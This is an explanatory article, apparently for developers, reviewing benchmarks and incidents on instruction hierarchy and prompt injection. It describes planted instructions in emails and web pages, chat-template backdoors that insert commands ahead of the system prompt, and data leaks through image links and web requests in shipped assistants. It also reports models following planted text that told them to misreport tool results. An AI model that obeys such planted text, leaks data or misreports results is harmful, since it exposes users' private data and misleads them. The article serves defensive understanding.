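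A developer usually needs a reply that keeps all the rules, and that share falls much faster. With six instructions, GPT-5.5 followed each one 85.8% of the time on average. If the failures were independent, the chance of a reply with none would be

0.858 × 0.858 × 0.858 × 0.858 × 0.858 × 0.858 = 0.40, or 40%.

The true figure was at least 50%, since GPT-5.5 first fell below half at seven instructions. One reason multiplying the average compliance rate gives too low a figure is that some prompts are harder than others. Suppose the model follows each instruction 95% of the time on half the prompts and 75% of the time on the other half. The average is 85%, and multiplying it across six instructions gives 38%. The model would actually follow all six instructions 74% of the time on the easy prompts and 18% of the time on the hard ones, or 46% overall.

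The gap is far wider when the figures pool strong and weak models. Given eight instructions, the 15 models together followed 40.7% of them. Raising that rate to the eighth power predicts a perfect reply in less than 0.1% of attempts, but the models followed all eight in 5.7% of attempts.

Failures also cluster when several rules depend on the same feature. A reply with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that relies on the sentence count, and two such rules had a correlation of 0.50. Most pairs showed almost no correlation, and the average was 0.07, which is why Vasileva treats failures as nearly independent. That assumption seems fair for explaining why success drops so steeply, but it is too pessimistic for predicting the failure rate of a particular prompt, so a developer should test the full set of instructions together. Multiplying the success rates for each rule is still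 useful for setting a target. For 90% of replies to follow all six independent rules, the model must follow each rule about 98.3% of the time.

Vasileva let three models make five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt followed every rule. The extra attempts raised the success rate by only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because a model that failed a prompt once tended to fail it again. Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference. Asking the model to check and correct its own reply raised GPT-5.5's share of perfect replies by 3.7 percentage points and had no effect on Claude Opus 4.7's.

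None of this measures whether a frontier model will leave out markup when told to. The test included markup only as something to produce, such as a table or a bulleted list. Vasileva's software removed bold, italics and headings before checking a reply, so adding them unasked didn't lower a model's score. Verma's ban on code fences remains the closest evidence for recent commercial models.

The travel site's developer therefore has reason to expect that a request for plain sentences will usually work when nobody wants an image, but will work less reliably as one of a dozen rules. Vasileva also wrote some prompts that no reply could satisfy, including ones that asked for numerals and forbade digits. Models followed the ban in 91% of those cases and the request in none, but both instructions came from the same person, so neither had more authority.

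## When a user or a document asks for the forbidden format

Models usually follow a simple format ban when nobody wants the forbidden format. Suppose the travel site's developer has told the assistant to write plain sentences without images, and a user asks to see a picture of the beach. The request is innocent, but the model can't satisfy both the developer and the user. In another conversation, a user asks for a summary of a hotel's web page, and the page contains an instruction for AI assistants to add an image, which neither the developer nor the user has asked for.

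Model makers handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a prompt. The system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, outranks the user, and the user outranks anything a tool returns, such as an email or a web page. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI formalised this ranking in 2024, and OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduces training examples meant to make models apply it more reliably. Models can still follow the wrong instruction, because they learn the hierarchy in training and no separate software enforces it the way a mask enforces a grammar.

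### How IH-Benchmark scores a conflict

McCauley and colleagues at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI systems, have measured these failures in the most detail. They tested 32 configurations, each combining a model with a setting such as its reasoning effort. They ran every configuration on 2,323 conflicts, five times each.

The user track contains 499 of the conflicts, each between a rule in the system prompt and the user's message. Some users ask outright for what the rule forbids. Others make an ordinary request that leads to it, such as asking for "a couple of examples" when the rule forbids the word "example". The format rules ban a word, a language or an output format, require a particular language or format, or concern disclaimers.

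The other 1,824 conflicts form the tool track. The user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of recent emails, and the tool's result contains a planted instruction. In the format scenarios, this instruction is to reply in another language, in capitals, with underscores instead of spaces or in a JSON code block, or to append an emoji or a disclaimer.

Code grades many of the replies by looking for a word, identifying the language or checking whether the reply is JSON. When the grade depends on meaning, another model applies a written rubric. The team compared that model's pass-or-fail grades with human labels on 300 replies and found no disagreement.

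On the user track, a model passes if its reply follows the developer's rule, and refusing the request can be enough when the rule is a prohibition. On the tool track, it passes if it doesn't follow the planted instruction. An empty reply always fails. A model can pass without finishing the user's task, so the scoring could reward models that refuse everything. The team therefore checked 10,000 passing replies from the tool track and found that about 96% had completed the task fully or substantially.

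### Half the planted format requests worked

On average, the 32 configurations followed the higher-ranking instruction on format in 84.5% of cases when a user asked them to break it, and in 49.8% when a tool's result did. These rates varied enormously between models. The table gives compliance rates for the 12 configurations that McCauley and colleagues present in most detail. Its last column, on disclosure, covers planted instructions to reveal or send out private information.

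| Model | Format, user asks | Format, tool result asks | Disclosure, tool result asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 97.9% | 87.6% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.9% | 87.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.8% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 96.3% | 70.5% | 99.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 98.2% | 52.8% | 46.7% |
| GLM 5 | 82.3% | 38.0% | 90.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 31.6% | 92.5% |
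| MiniMax M2.5 | 71.5% | 16.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 77.6% | 11.1% | 49.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 85.4% | 5.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 62.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.5% | 49.8% | 80.3% |

The two GPT models ran at medium reasoning effort, and Gemma and Grok ran with reasoning switched on.

A developer could not have predicted the middle column from the one before it. When users asked for a forbidden format, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite kept to the developer's rules about as often as the average model, but it followed 95% of the format requests planted in tool results. Claude Opus 4.6 gave way to users in about one case in twelve and never to a tool result. Its perfect score comes from 2,880 replies (576 scenarios with five runs each), which would support a fairly low upper limit on its failure rate against these particular instructions but provide little evidence about others. Its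 successor, Opus 4.7, scored 94.3%.

On the tool track, GPT 5.4's format score rose from 74.1% at low reasoning effort to 87.6% at medium effort. When a user asked for the forbidden format, the two settings scored almost the same.

Qwen's 1.1% does not come from an inability to do the tasks. McCauley and colleagues also ran 365 control scenarios, in which the user's request was compatible with the developer's rule or the tool's result contained no planted instructions. The 32 configurations passed 96.6% of these controls on the user track and 98.3% on the tool track. Qwen passed 94.8% and 97.9%. These are not compliance rates for format, because they cover every kind of task in the benchmark and the tool-track controls mainly check that the model did what the user asked. They do show that models that scored very low when there were planted instructions could handle the same emails and files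 without those instructions.

The gap between 84.5% and 49.8% reflects more than where the request came from. On the user track, the system prompt stated the rule the user wanted to break. On the tool track, nobody had told the model to avoid capitals or emoji, and following the planted request was a failure only because a request in an email has no authority. So 49.8% is the rate at which models ignored an unauthorised request, which may be harder for them than keeping a stated rule.

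The travel site's developer needs to know what happens when her system prompt forbids images and a web page asks for one. Neither track measures that combination directly. An explicit ban might well help, but a model that follows 95% of planted requests when it has no rule about format would have to follow far fewer with a rule to be safe.

### The ban on an output format

One group of user-track scenarios comes close to the developer's own rule, because the system prompt forbids an output format. It contains only 15 scenarios, and McCauley and colleagues publish no separate score for it. But for the strongest models, the average over all the format rules sets a minimum. There are six groups of format scenarios on that track, and each counts equally. GPT 5.4 scored 97.9%, so its shortfalls in the six groups add up to

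6 × (100 − 97.9) = 12.6 percentage points.

Even if all of those failures involved the forbidden output format, GPT 5.4 would have followed the ban about 87% of the time. The same calculation gives at least 93% for Gemma 4 31B, but only 50% for Claude Opus 4.6, a lower bound too low to be useful.

The tool track's format tests include one structured payload, a planted request for a JSON code block, which has 96 scenarios but no published score of its own. Average compliance for all six kinds of planted format request was between 45.9% and 57.0%, so the average model resisted the request for a code block about half the time. Models seem to have treated it much like a request for capitals or an emoji.

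### Why secrets fared better than form

Compliance on disclosure averaged 80.3% on the tool track, about 30 points higher than on format. Ten of the 12 models in the table did better on disclosure. Claude Opus 4.6 had perfect scores on both, and Grok 4.20 did slightly worse on disclosure. The reason for the gap matters a great deal for an image link that carries private data, because such a link is both an unwanted format and a leak.

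One likely reason is that model developers have strong motives to train models against leaking customers' data and hardly any to train them against using a stray emoji. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that were harmless in themselves, to separate obedience to the hierarchy from general safety training, but they acknowledge that some of the actions they tested may overlap with behaviour that vendors have trained against.

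The harmlessness of format changes can't fully explain why models comply with requests for them, since models also complied when the planted text told them to misreport what the tool had returned, which harms the user. Compliance with that instruction averaged 45.4%, slightly below the rate for each of the format requests. Models resisted an instruction to close other customers' support tickets 94.0% of the time. Perhaps models are more easily led to change the reply they are already writing than to take an additional action.

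Some of the 30 points may instead reflect differences in the test settings. Tool-track scenarios come in 24 versions, which combine three levels of warning in the system prompt, two phrasings of the user's request and four presentations of the planted text. Each format request has 96 scenarios, 24 in each of four generic settings: email, calendar, file and web page. In those settings, the system prompt is one line long, and the conversation already contains the tool's result when the model starts to write. The disclosure scenarios use two simulated assistants, one for coding and one for health support, with 24 versions each. These assistants have fuller system prompts and choose their own tool calls. The setting may also explain some of the difference between false summaries and closed tickets, because the false summaries come from the generic settings and the tickets from the simulated health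 assistant.

The user track also gives reason to doubt that models are good at keeping secrets in general. When the request came from a user, average compliance was 82.0% on disclosure and 84.5% on format.

Nor is 80.3% a comforting figure for the travel site. It averages two kinds of scenario with equal weight. In the one set in health support, the planted text tries to obtain details of other people's tickets, and models resisted 86.8% of the time. The other tries to make a coding assistant send the names of local files to an outside web address. For the average to be 80.3%, compliance there must have been about 74%:

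(86.8 + 73.8) ÷ 2 = 80.3.

Configurations followed the planted text about a quarter of the time on average, even in the scenario most like a data leak through a web request.

The benchmark contains no image links. A model might treat an image link as decoration, in which case a compliance rate near 50% would be the better estimate. Or it might recognise the private data in the address and resist more often. Only tests that plant requests for image links can show which happens.

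### What stronger wording changed

A developer who reads these numbers will probably want to strengthen her system prompt. McCauley and colleagues tested stronger prompts on both tracks, but they report the results for each wording only across all categories combined, including topics, facts and tool use, with no separate score for format.

The user track compared a plain statement of the rule with a version that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it and ruled out encoded versions of the forbidden content. When users directly asked for that content, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. The average fell to 85.0% with a still stricter version that prescribed the exact refusal. Replies that kept the original rule but worded the refusal differently now counted as failures, so the drop doesn't mean that models broke the original rule more often. DeepSeek V3.1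 fell from 88.6% to 41.1% because of this stricter scoring. A developer who only wants to keep images out doesn't need to prescribe the wording of the refusal.

On the tool track, the system prompt contained either no warning about tool results, a brief instruction to treat them as untrusted, or a detailed warning about prompt injection.

| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
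| GPT 5.4 | 93.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.8% | 98.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Mean of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Grok and Nova scored almost the same without a warning, but the detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's score and barely changed Nova's. A developer could not have predicted from the scores without a warning which model a better prompt would help.

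For the best models, the pooled scores still set a minimum for the format score. The tool track weights its six categories equally, so if GPT 5.4 failed 0.5% overall with the detailed warning, its format score at that level must have been at least about 97%, since 6 × 0.5 = 3. Its format score over all three levels was 87.6%, so the warning must have made a real difference to format as well. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the minimum is 91%, compared with 86.6% over all levels. A detailed warning is easy to add and clearly worth including with models like these. With Qwen it would accomplish nothing, and the average of 76.2% means that nearly one in four planted instructions still works.

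### Fixed attacks flatter the score

The team presented each planted instruction in four versions, each adding something to the one before. Average compliance, pooled across all categories, fell from 75.4% for the plainest version to 64.0% for the most elaborate.

The hardest version to resist varied by model. The most elaborate version cut Nova 2 Lite's compliance from 46.2% to 12.4%, while Grok 4.20 resisted that version far more often than the plainest one (77.2% against 50.6%). Detailed warnings narrowed the average gap between the two versions from 14.8 points to 7.9.

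An attacker would take advantage of these differences. The headline score for each model averages the four presentations, which is the rate an attacker would face by picking one at random each time. An attacker who tried all four on Nova 2 Lite and kept the most effective one would face a compliance rate of 12.4% instead of the average of 32.6%. An adaptive attacker could also write new presentations that aren't in the benchmark, so the published rates probably overstate compliance under a determined attack.

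A reply that passes can also be unsafe when the payload is markup. Where a model judged whether replies had adopted the planted instruction, it classed 13% of them as "exposed, no adoption", which counts as a pass. These replies presumably mentioned the planted text without obeying it. Mentioning a planted emoji or false claim is harmless and may even help the user, but a warning that repeated a planted image link could still cause the image to load.

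### When the user pushes back

On the user track, it made little difference whether the user asked for the breach directly. Models kept the developer's rule in an average of 85.8% of cases across all categories when the user asked outright for the breach, and in 83.1% when an ordinary request led to it. Grok 4.20's rate was ten points lower with ordinary requests than with outright ones. For the travel assistant, "what does the beach look like?" may therefore be a slightly harder test than a demand for a picture, because the model has to infer that a helpful answer would break the rule.

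Users can also tell a model to disregard its instructions. Yeo and Kim (2026), in *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*, tested this with 16 multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They took questions about pictures, such as which fruit is on a table, and added a rule in the system message, such as a format rule requiring a JSON object with the coordinates of each item. A human reviewer checked the combinations of question and rule, and 2,258 remained. They ran each combination once with a user message compatible with the rule and once with a message that explicitly told the model to ignore it.

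With the compatible messages, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B scored 35.7 on format, one of the better results among the open models. When the user pushed back, its score fell to 1.2. Yeo and Kim's scoring combines compliance with correctness. A reply that breaks the format rule gets zero, and any other reply gets the marks for its answer. A reply in perfect JSON that names the wrong fruit therefore also gets zero, so neither number is a compliance rate.

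Other results from the same test suggest that Qwen's fall was mostly a loss of compliance. Across all five categories of rule, the share of its replies that followed the rule fell from 60.9% to 8.4%, while its score for the answers fell only from 46.2 to 41.5. The model still interpreted the picture about as well as before, but it followed the user's instructions instead of the rule.

For GPT-5.4, the joint score is misleading in the opposite direction. The model's compliance over all categories hardly changed, at 83.5% without pushback and 83.3% with it, but the marks for its answers fell from 48.4 to 36.9. Its format score fell from 43.2 to 35.2, which looks like a moderate loss of compliance. Claude Opus 4.7's format score fell from 47.3 to 32.9, and its compliance over all categories also fell a little, from 79.4% to 75.0%.

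The larger Qwen models kept fewer of the rules under pushback. The 2-billion-parameter version kept 19.1%, the 8-billion version 17.3% and the 32-billion version 8.4%. Yeo and Kim suspect that better training in following users has taught these models to obey whoever spoke last. They also compared five styles of pushback on the 8-billion version, and even a polite personal excuse cut compliance from 55.1% to 25.5%. They did not compare the styles on any other model, so GPT-5.4 and Claude may react differently.

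One GPT model wrote the rules and another graded the replies, which could favour OpenAI's models. Yeo and Kim had two other models regrade nine of the 16 to check for this, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain. Grading bias seems unlikely to produce a gap as wide as that between 83.3% and 8.4%.

### The earlier result, and how far models have come

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) had already found that the system prompt carried surprisingly little authority. They gave six models from 2024 a hundred writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan. The system prompt and the user made conflicting demands about the form of the reply, such as at least ten sentences versus fewer than five, English versus French, or capitals versus lower case. The researchers tested each conflict both ways, swapping which demand appeared in the system prompt, so that a model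 could not score well just by tending to write short texts.

When only one of the demands was present, the models met it in 74.8% to 90.8% of replies. When the demands conflicted, the models followed the system prompt in 9.6% (Qwen 2.5 7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of replies on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 29.9% and GPT-4o in 40.8%. The models also had default tendencies, which often determined the format regardless of who had asked for it. All six tended to use lower case, write at least ten sentences, and leave out keywords, but they differed widely on length in words. The tendency to leave out keywords would help a developer whose rule is a ban.

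Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt that it must always follow the rule raised its score from 47.0% to 63.8% with short instructions, but only from 35.8% to 40.7% with longer, more realistic ones. Labelling both demands and stating which should win worked much better, raising Llama 3.1 70B from 14.2% to 75.8%. But a developer can hardly label a demand that the user hasn't typed yet. The labels also worked about as well, or better, when the statement of priority was in the user's message. This suggests that the models responded to the clarity of the statement and gave it no extra weight for being in the system prompt.

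Much of the gap between GPT-4o's 40.8% in Geng and colleagues' test and GPT 5.4's 97.9% on format in IH-Benchmark comes from the change of test. GPT-4o took both tests, and in IH-Benchmark it kept 80.1% of plainly stated rules when users directly asked it to break them. That score pools all categories, some of them easy, and a refusal can satisfy a prohibition. Geng and colleagues counted a reply as obedient only if it fully met the system prompt's demand, so refusals and compromises counted as failures.

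Comparing models within one test is fairer. In Yeo and Kim's test, GPT-4o kept 30.4% of the rules when the user pushed back, and GPT-5.4 kept 83.3%. OpenAI's models seem to have become much better at following a developer's rule when a user objects, although GPT-5.4 still failed about one time in six.

All three tests stop after one user message. Someone who asked for a picture of the beach and received a paragraph may well ask again, and by then the system prompt is further back in the conversation. Yeo and Kim cite Li and colleagues, who found that a system message loses influence as a conversation grows longer. If that still holds for current models, a user's third request will succeed more often than the single requests in these tests did.

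## How often planted text produces a link or a request

In IH-Benchmark, planted requests for harmless format changes, such as adding an emoji or writing in capitals, worked about half the time, but these changes can't send anyone's data to an outsider. Three studies from 2026 are closer to the travel assistant's problem. In one, planted text made an agent contact an outside server in nearly nine runs out of ten. In another, models wrote a given link at a similar rate when the instruction came from a trusted source. The third study confirmed no successful attacks.

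### A page summary that also sent a request

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a small agent around the open model Qwen 2.5 7B and gave it a tool for making web requests. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The software fetched the page and put its text into the prompt, which also held a dummy secret standing in for private data. The attacked pages contained a planted instruction to contact a server that the researchers controlled and include the secret. The server logged every request it received, so the researchers could tell whether an attack had worked without judging the model's text.

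The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 attacked runs, or 88.1% (the paper's abstract says about 89%). It never did so in 120 control runs with ordinary pages, but this was almost certain in advance because those pages didn't contain the server's address and the agent was very unlikely to guess it. The control runs confirm that only attacks led to logged contacts, but they don't measure how often such an agent makes other unwanted requests.

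The 88.1% combines two rates. When the planted text asked for a single request, the agent made it in 238 of 240 runs (99.2%). When the text asked for a series of requests, the agent made at least one in 185 of 240 (77.1%). Lan and colleagues suggest that the longer instruction gave the model more steps to get wrong. For single requests, the planted text's position on the page made little difference.

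Some requests did not contain the secret. In the single-request runs, the emission rate was 99.2%, but the first request contained the secret in 232 of 240 runs, an attack success rate of 96.7%. The leak figures for the series of requests are unreliable. The paper reports secret data in the first request in 26.3% of runs and somewhere in the first three in 15.8%, but under its own definition the second figure can't be lower than the first. The count of runs that contacted the server doesn't depend on either figure.

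In 95% of the successful attacks, the user received an ordinary summary with no sign of the request. The payload was a tool call, which never appears in the final reply.

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions favoured the attacker. The system prompt contained only an explanation of the tool-call format, and the secret was in plain view. In a smaller test, a stern warning in the system prompt cut the successes from 30 out of 30 to 20 out of 30. The team still calls its rates a lower bound, because a determined attacker would write better text. That may be true of this agent, but a product with a better-trained model could have a much lower rate. The team also argues that stronger models may be more at risk because they follow instructions more reliably, but it tested no other model.

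### An instruction that nothing opposes

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, tested how reliably models follow an instruction to write a link when nothing suggests the instruction is untrustworthy. An open model usually comes with a chat template, a short program that arranges the system prompt and messages into the token sequence the model expects. The team altered this template, as someone might before offering the model for download. The altered template behaved normally until a user's message contained a certain phrase, then inserted an instruction ahead of the developer's system prompt, where the model would give it the highest authority.

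In the emission test, the inserted instruction was to include a particular web address in the reply. For two of the three forms of the address, users asked general-knowledge questions and wanted references if relevant, so a link suited the answer. The test covered 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the address. On average, the models included it in about 90% of replies when the instruction was to show it openly, 81% when it was to hide it from the reader, and 67% when it was to encode it. If either the phrase or the altered template was missing, the rate was zero for every model, but the address was then nowhere in the prompt, as with the ordinary pages in Lan and colleagues' test.

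Nine of the 18 models wrote the visible address in all 200 of their replies. Among the Llama models, the rate rose with size:

| Model | Replies with the visible address |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% |

Nothing in the prompt gave the smaller models a reason to resist, so they probably failed because they were worse at following instructions. This supports half of Lan and colleagues' argument, that stronger models follow a trusted instruction more reliably, but the test can't show whether they also follow an untrusted one.

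The 67% for the encoded form, which came from 100 coding questions per model, is less reliable. Llama 3.1 8B never produced it, while the far smaller Llama 3.2 1B did in 80% of replies. All 18 models' rates are also exact multiples of 20%, which would be very unlikely if the 100 questions were independent. Many of the questions probably succeeded or failed together, which would make the paper's confidence intervals too narrow.

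These rates measure how often the model wrote the address. The test ended with the model's text, so no browser loaded the address, which contained no private data. Fogel and colleagues also used altered templates with agents, whose actions have effects outside the reply. A web-browsing agent sent dummy payment details to the researchers' server in all four of its trials, then completed the purchase as usual.

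Larger tests with agents gave lower rates. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office and travel tasks, the inserted instruction achieved its goal in 68.9% of episodes with GPT-OSS-20B, 60.9% with Mistral-8B and 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. The same three models had written the visible link in 100%, 95% and 100% of replies. In about 46% of the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, the model's reasoning covered only the user's task, and in another 28% the model ran out of tokens before it could act, so Fogel and colleagues don't credit it with better resistance. An attack that needs a correct tool call can fail in more ways than one that needs a line of text, even when the model would follow either instruction.

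### No confirmed hijack in 104 cases

In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether a planted page reaches the model at all, a step that comes before any link or request. They wrote pages designed to rank well for known questions about scientific claims. Depending on the search method, 84.5% to 94.1% of these pages appeared among the ten results that the system would pass to a model. A screen trained on the same kinds of page cut this to between 13.8% and 15.8%. The team didn't test the screen against an attacker who knew about it.

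In a follow-up, they took 104 cases in which the planted page had reached the top five and gave the results to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The models had to say whether the sources supported a claim, contradicted it or left it open, and add a short explanation. The planted text asked for some other writing or analysis. The team ran every case with an ordinary prompt and with one that labelled the retrieved text as untrusted.

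The team confirmed no case in which either model performed the planted task. Four cases in each group of 104 remained unresolved because the planted task was too vague for a program to check. If the model performed the task in all four, the rate would be 3.8%. That seems unlikely, since the same four cases were also unresolved when the models saw pages without the planted text, which suggests that the uncertainty comes from the check rather than the models' behavior.

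Because the result was already zero with the ordinary prompt, the warning could not improve it, and the test provides no evidence about whether warnings work. The zero also doesn't show that the models recognised the attack. On clean pages with the ordinary prompt, Qwen3-4B judged 40.0% of claims correctly and Phi-4-mini 52.2%, while random guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. Models this weak at their main task may have been unable to carry out a second one.

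Zhou and colleagues also report a weakness in their scoring. The two people who were to grade the replies independently were unavailable, and the team finalized its automatic rule after looking at preliminary labels. The final rule rejected seven provisional hijacks because they lacked the requested output.

### Why the results differ so much

| | *Silent Egress* | Chat-template test | *SearchInject* |
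|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the instruction | A web page | Ahead of the system prompt | One of five retrieved texts |
| What it asked for | A web request | A link in the reply | An unrelated text task |
| The user's task | Summarise the page | Mostly questions, with references | Judge a claim in a fixed format |
| Evidence of success | The server's log | GPT-4o's reading of the reply | A program's check of the reply |
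| Result | 88.1% | 90%, 81% and 67% | None confirmed in 104 cases |

The choice of models can't explain the zero result. Both of Zhou and colleagues' models were also among the 18 in the chat-template test, where Qwen3-4B wrote the visible link in every reply and Phi-4-mini wrote it in 77% of its replies.

Qwen 2.5 7B, which was tested in both of the other studies, wrote the link in all 200 replies when the instruction was in the template, and sent the single request in 238 of 240 runs when the instruction was on a web page. The source of the instruction seems to have mattered little to the results, even though a retrieved page has much less authority than text placed ahead of the system prompt. Authority might still explain the difference, since the payloads were different and the comparison is rough.

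The stricter scoring accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even if all seven rejected replies had come from the same group of 104 cases, that group's rate would have been under 7%.

The task seems the most likely cause. Lan and colleagues' agent had a tool for web requests and a prompt that explained how to call it, and the planted text described the web request as a necessary part of the work. In the chat-template test, a link was a natural addition to an answer with references. Zhou and colleagues' models had no tools. They had to choose one of three labels and had at most 128 tokens for the whole answer, and the planted instruction was unrelated to the claim. They saw at most 450 characters of each source.

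Nobody has confirmed this by changing one condition at a time. A useful experiment would keep the models and questions the same, put the same request for a link in the template and then in a retrieved page, and vary how much freedom the models had in their answers.

The travel assistant summarises pages in free text, as Lan and colleagues' agent did, and its replies can contain links, as in the chat-template test. The zero result therefore gives its developer little reassurance. If she uses a small open model with no special protection, it is safer to assume the high rates apply.

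### What developers report for frontier models

Frontier models do far better than that. Developers publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the Opus 5 card's results on an indirect injection benchmark. The rates give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

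| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. The security firm Gray Swan made the benchmark, but the comparison was published by Anthropic, which had an interest in how it ranked against competitors. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published that month, was more positive about OpenAI's own models, stating that they score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be of further use. If those models included GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored nearly perfectly on the common tests but had a 20% failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

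Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The 97.13% in the title of Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) comes from OpenAI and implies a failure rate of about 2.9%. Comparing that rate with Anthropic's 2.0% would require knowing how many attempts each attack allowed and how strong the attacks were.

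Google's newest models do well in Gray Swan's tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. The rate was 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* also reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. So the high rate in *Silent Egress* isn't only due to its model being old and small. Some current models are still easy to hijack, and developers who host a model themselves may well choose one of them.

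### The same model in different tests

How often planted text succeeds depends heavily on what the model is connected to. VentureBeat, citing the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that all 200 attempted attacks failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

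The failure rate depends as much on the attacker. Opus 4.8 failed on 0.5% of single attempts in the benchmark that Schneier quotes. VentureBeat reports from the model's card that an adaptive attacker (Gray Swan's automated tool) succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, about 14 times as often. The older Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of zero in coding, although a change in the attacks or the environment could account for the difference.

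Browsing is closest to the travel assistant's work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 browsing test scenarios. The result is impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about 2%.

Progress has nonetheless been fast. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, in a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, a smaller increase than if the attempts had been independent. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts is far lower, though the two benchmarks may not contain the same attacks.

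### Completed attacks and emitted payloads

All these figures for frontier models are attack success rates, reported without emission rates. The travel site's developer needs an emission rate to know how much an output filter would have to catch.

An adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the model must have emitted a working payload at least that often. With safeguards, the attacker succeeded on 2.09% of attempts, about 30% of the rate without them. That 30% would be the safeguards' miss rate only if they acted on the model's output alone and the attacks stayed the same. But safeguards may also screen incoming text, which would prevent some payloads from being written, and an adaptive attacker would change its attacks.

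Lan and colleagues counted attempted and completed requests separately when they tested defences. With an allow-list in place, their agent still tried to contact the attacker's server in all 30 runs (an emission rate of 100%), but no request got through (an attack success rate of zero). Someone who saw only the attack success rate might conclude that the model had learned to resist, and remove the allow-list even though it was the only control that was working.

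## Image and link leaks in deployed assistants

Lan and colleagues' agent leaked only a dummy secret, and only to the testers' own server. Since 2023, security researchers have shown that assistants in shipped products could leak people's conversations, emails and files in much the same way. The leaked data was usually in the URL of an image that loaded automatically or of a web page that the assistant opened. Several of these products already had an output check, which the researchers bypassed.

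### ChatGPT and Bing Chat in 2023

*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, April 2023) describes a finding by Roman Samoilenko. ChatGPT would display images from any host, so hostile text could make it write an image link with part of the conversation in the address. In Samoilenko's demonstration, a web page added the hostile text to whatever the user copied from it, which the user then pasted into ChatGPT. The image was a single pixel, too small to notice.

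OpenAI began to address the problem in December, eight months later, by having ChatGPT's web page check with an OpenAI service whether an image was safe before displaying it. The change was in the renderer, so the model could still write the link. Willison called the fix "half-baked" at the time, partly because he expected a creative attacker could hide data in a form the check would accept. The iPhone app also didn't have the check yet. A vendor that relies on the renderer has to fix every program that displays the model's output.

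Embrace The Red reported the Bing Chat leak to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft confirmed a fix on 15 June. A comment or advertisement on a web page could make the assistant send out a summary of the page and the conversation, along with any password on the page. In the demonstration, the image appeared only after two more exchanges, so a user would have had little reason to connect it with the page.

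The fix introduced a network rule called a content security policy, a list of permitted hosts that a website sends to the browser. This allow-list named four of Microsoft's own hosts. Embrace The Red's old tests stopped working, but Microsoft also seemed to have blocked the blog's test domain, which alone could explain the failures. The policy is therefore better evidence of a general fix than the failed tests.

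### Image rules in 2024, and the Imprompter study

Other vendors fixed the same problem over the following year, and some fixes restricted users more than others. Amazon Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, could leak the chat history through a link to a hostile site. According to Willison, Amazon stopped it from showing any links. GitHub Copilot Chat could leak the private code it was helping with, and GitHub disabled only image links to untrusted domains. Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about a user's documents, could leak one document because of an instruction planted in another. Google received a report of the flaw in December 2023 and deployed a fix on 18 April 2024.

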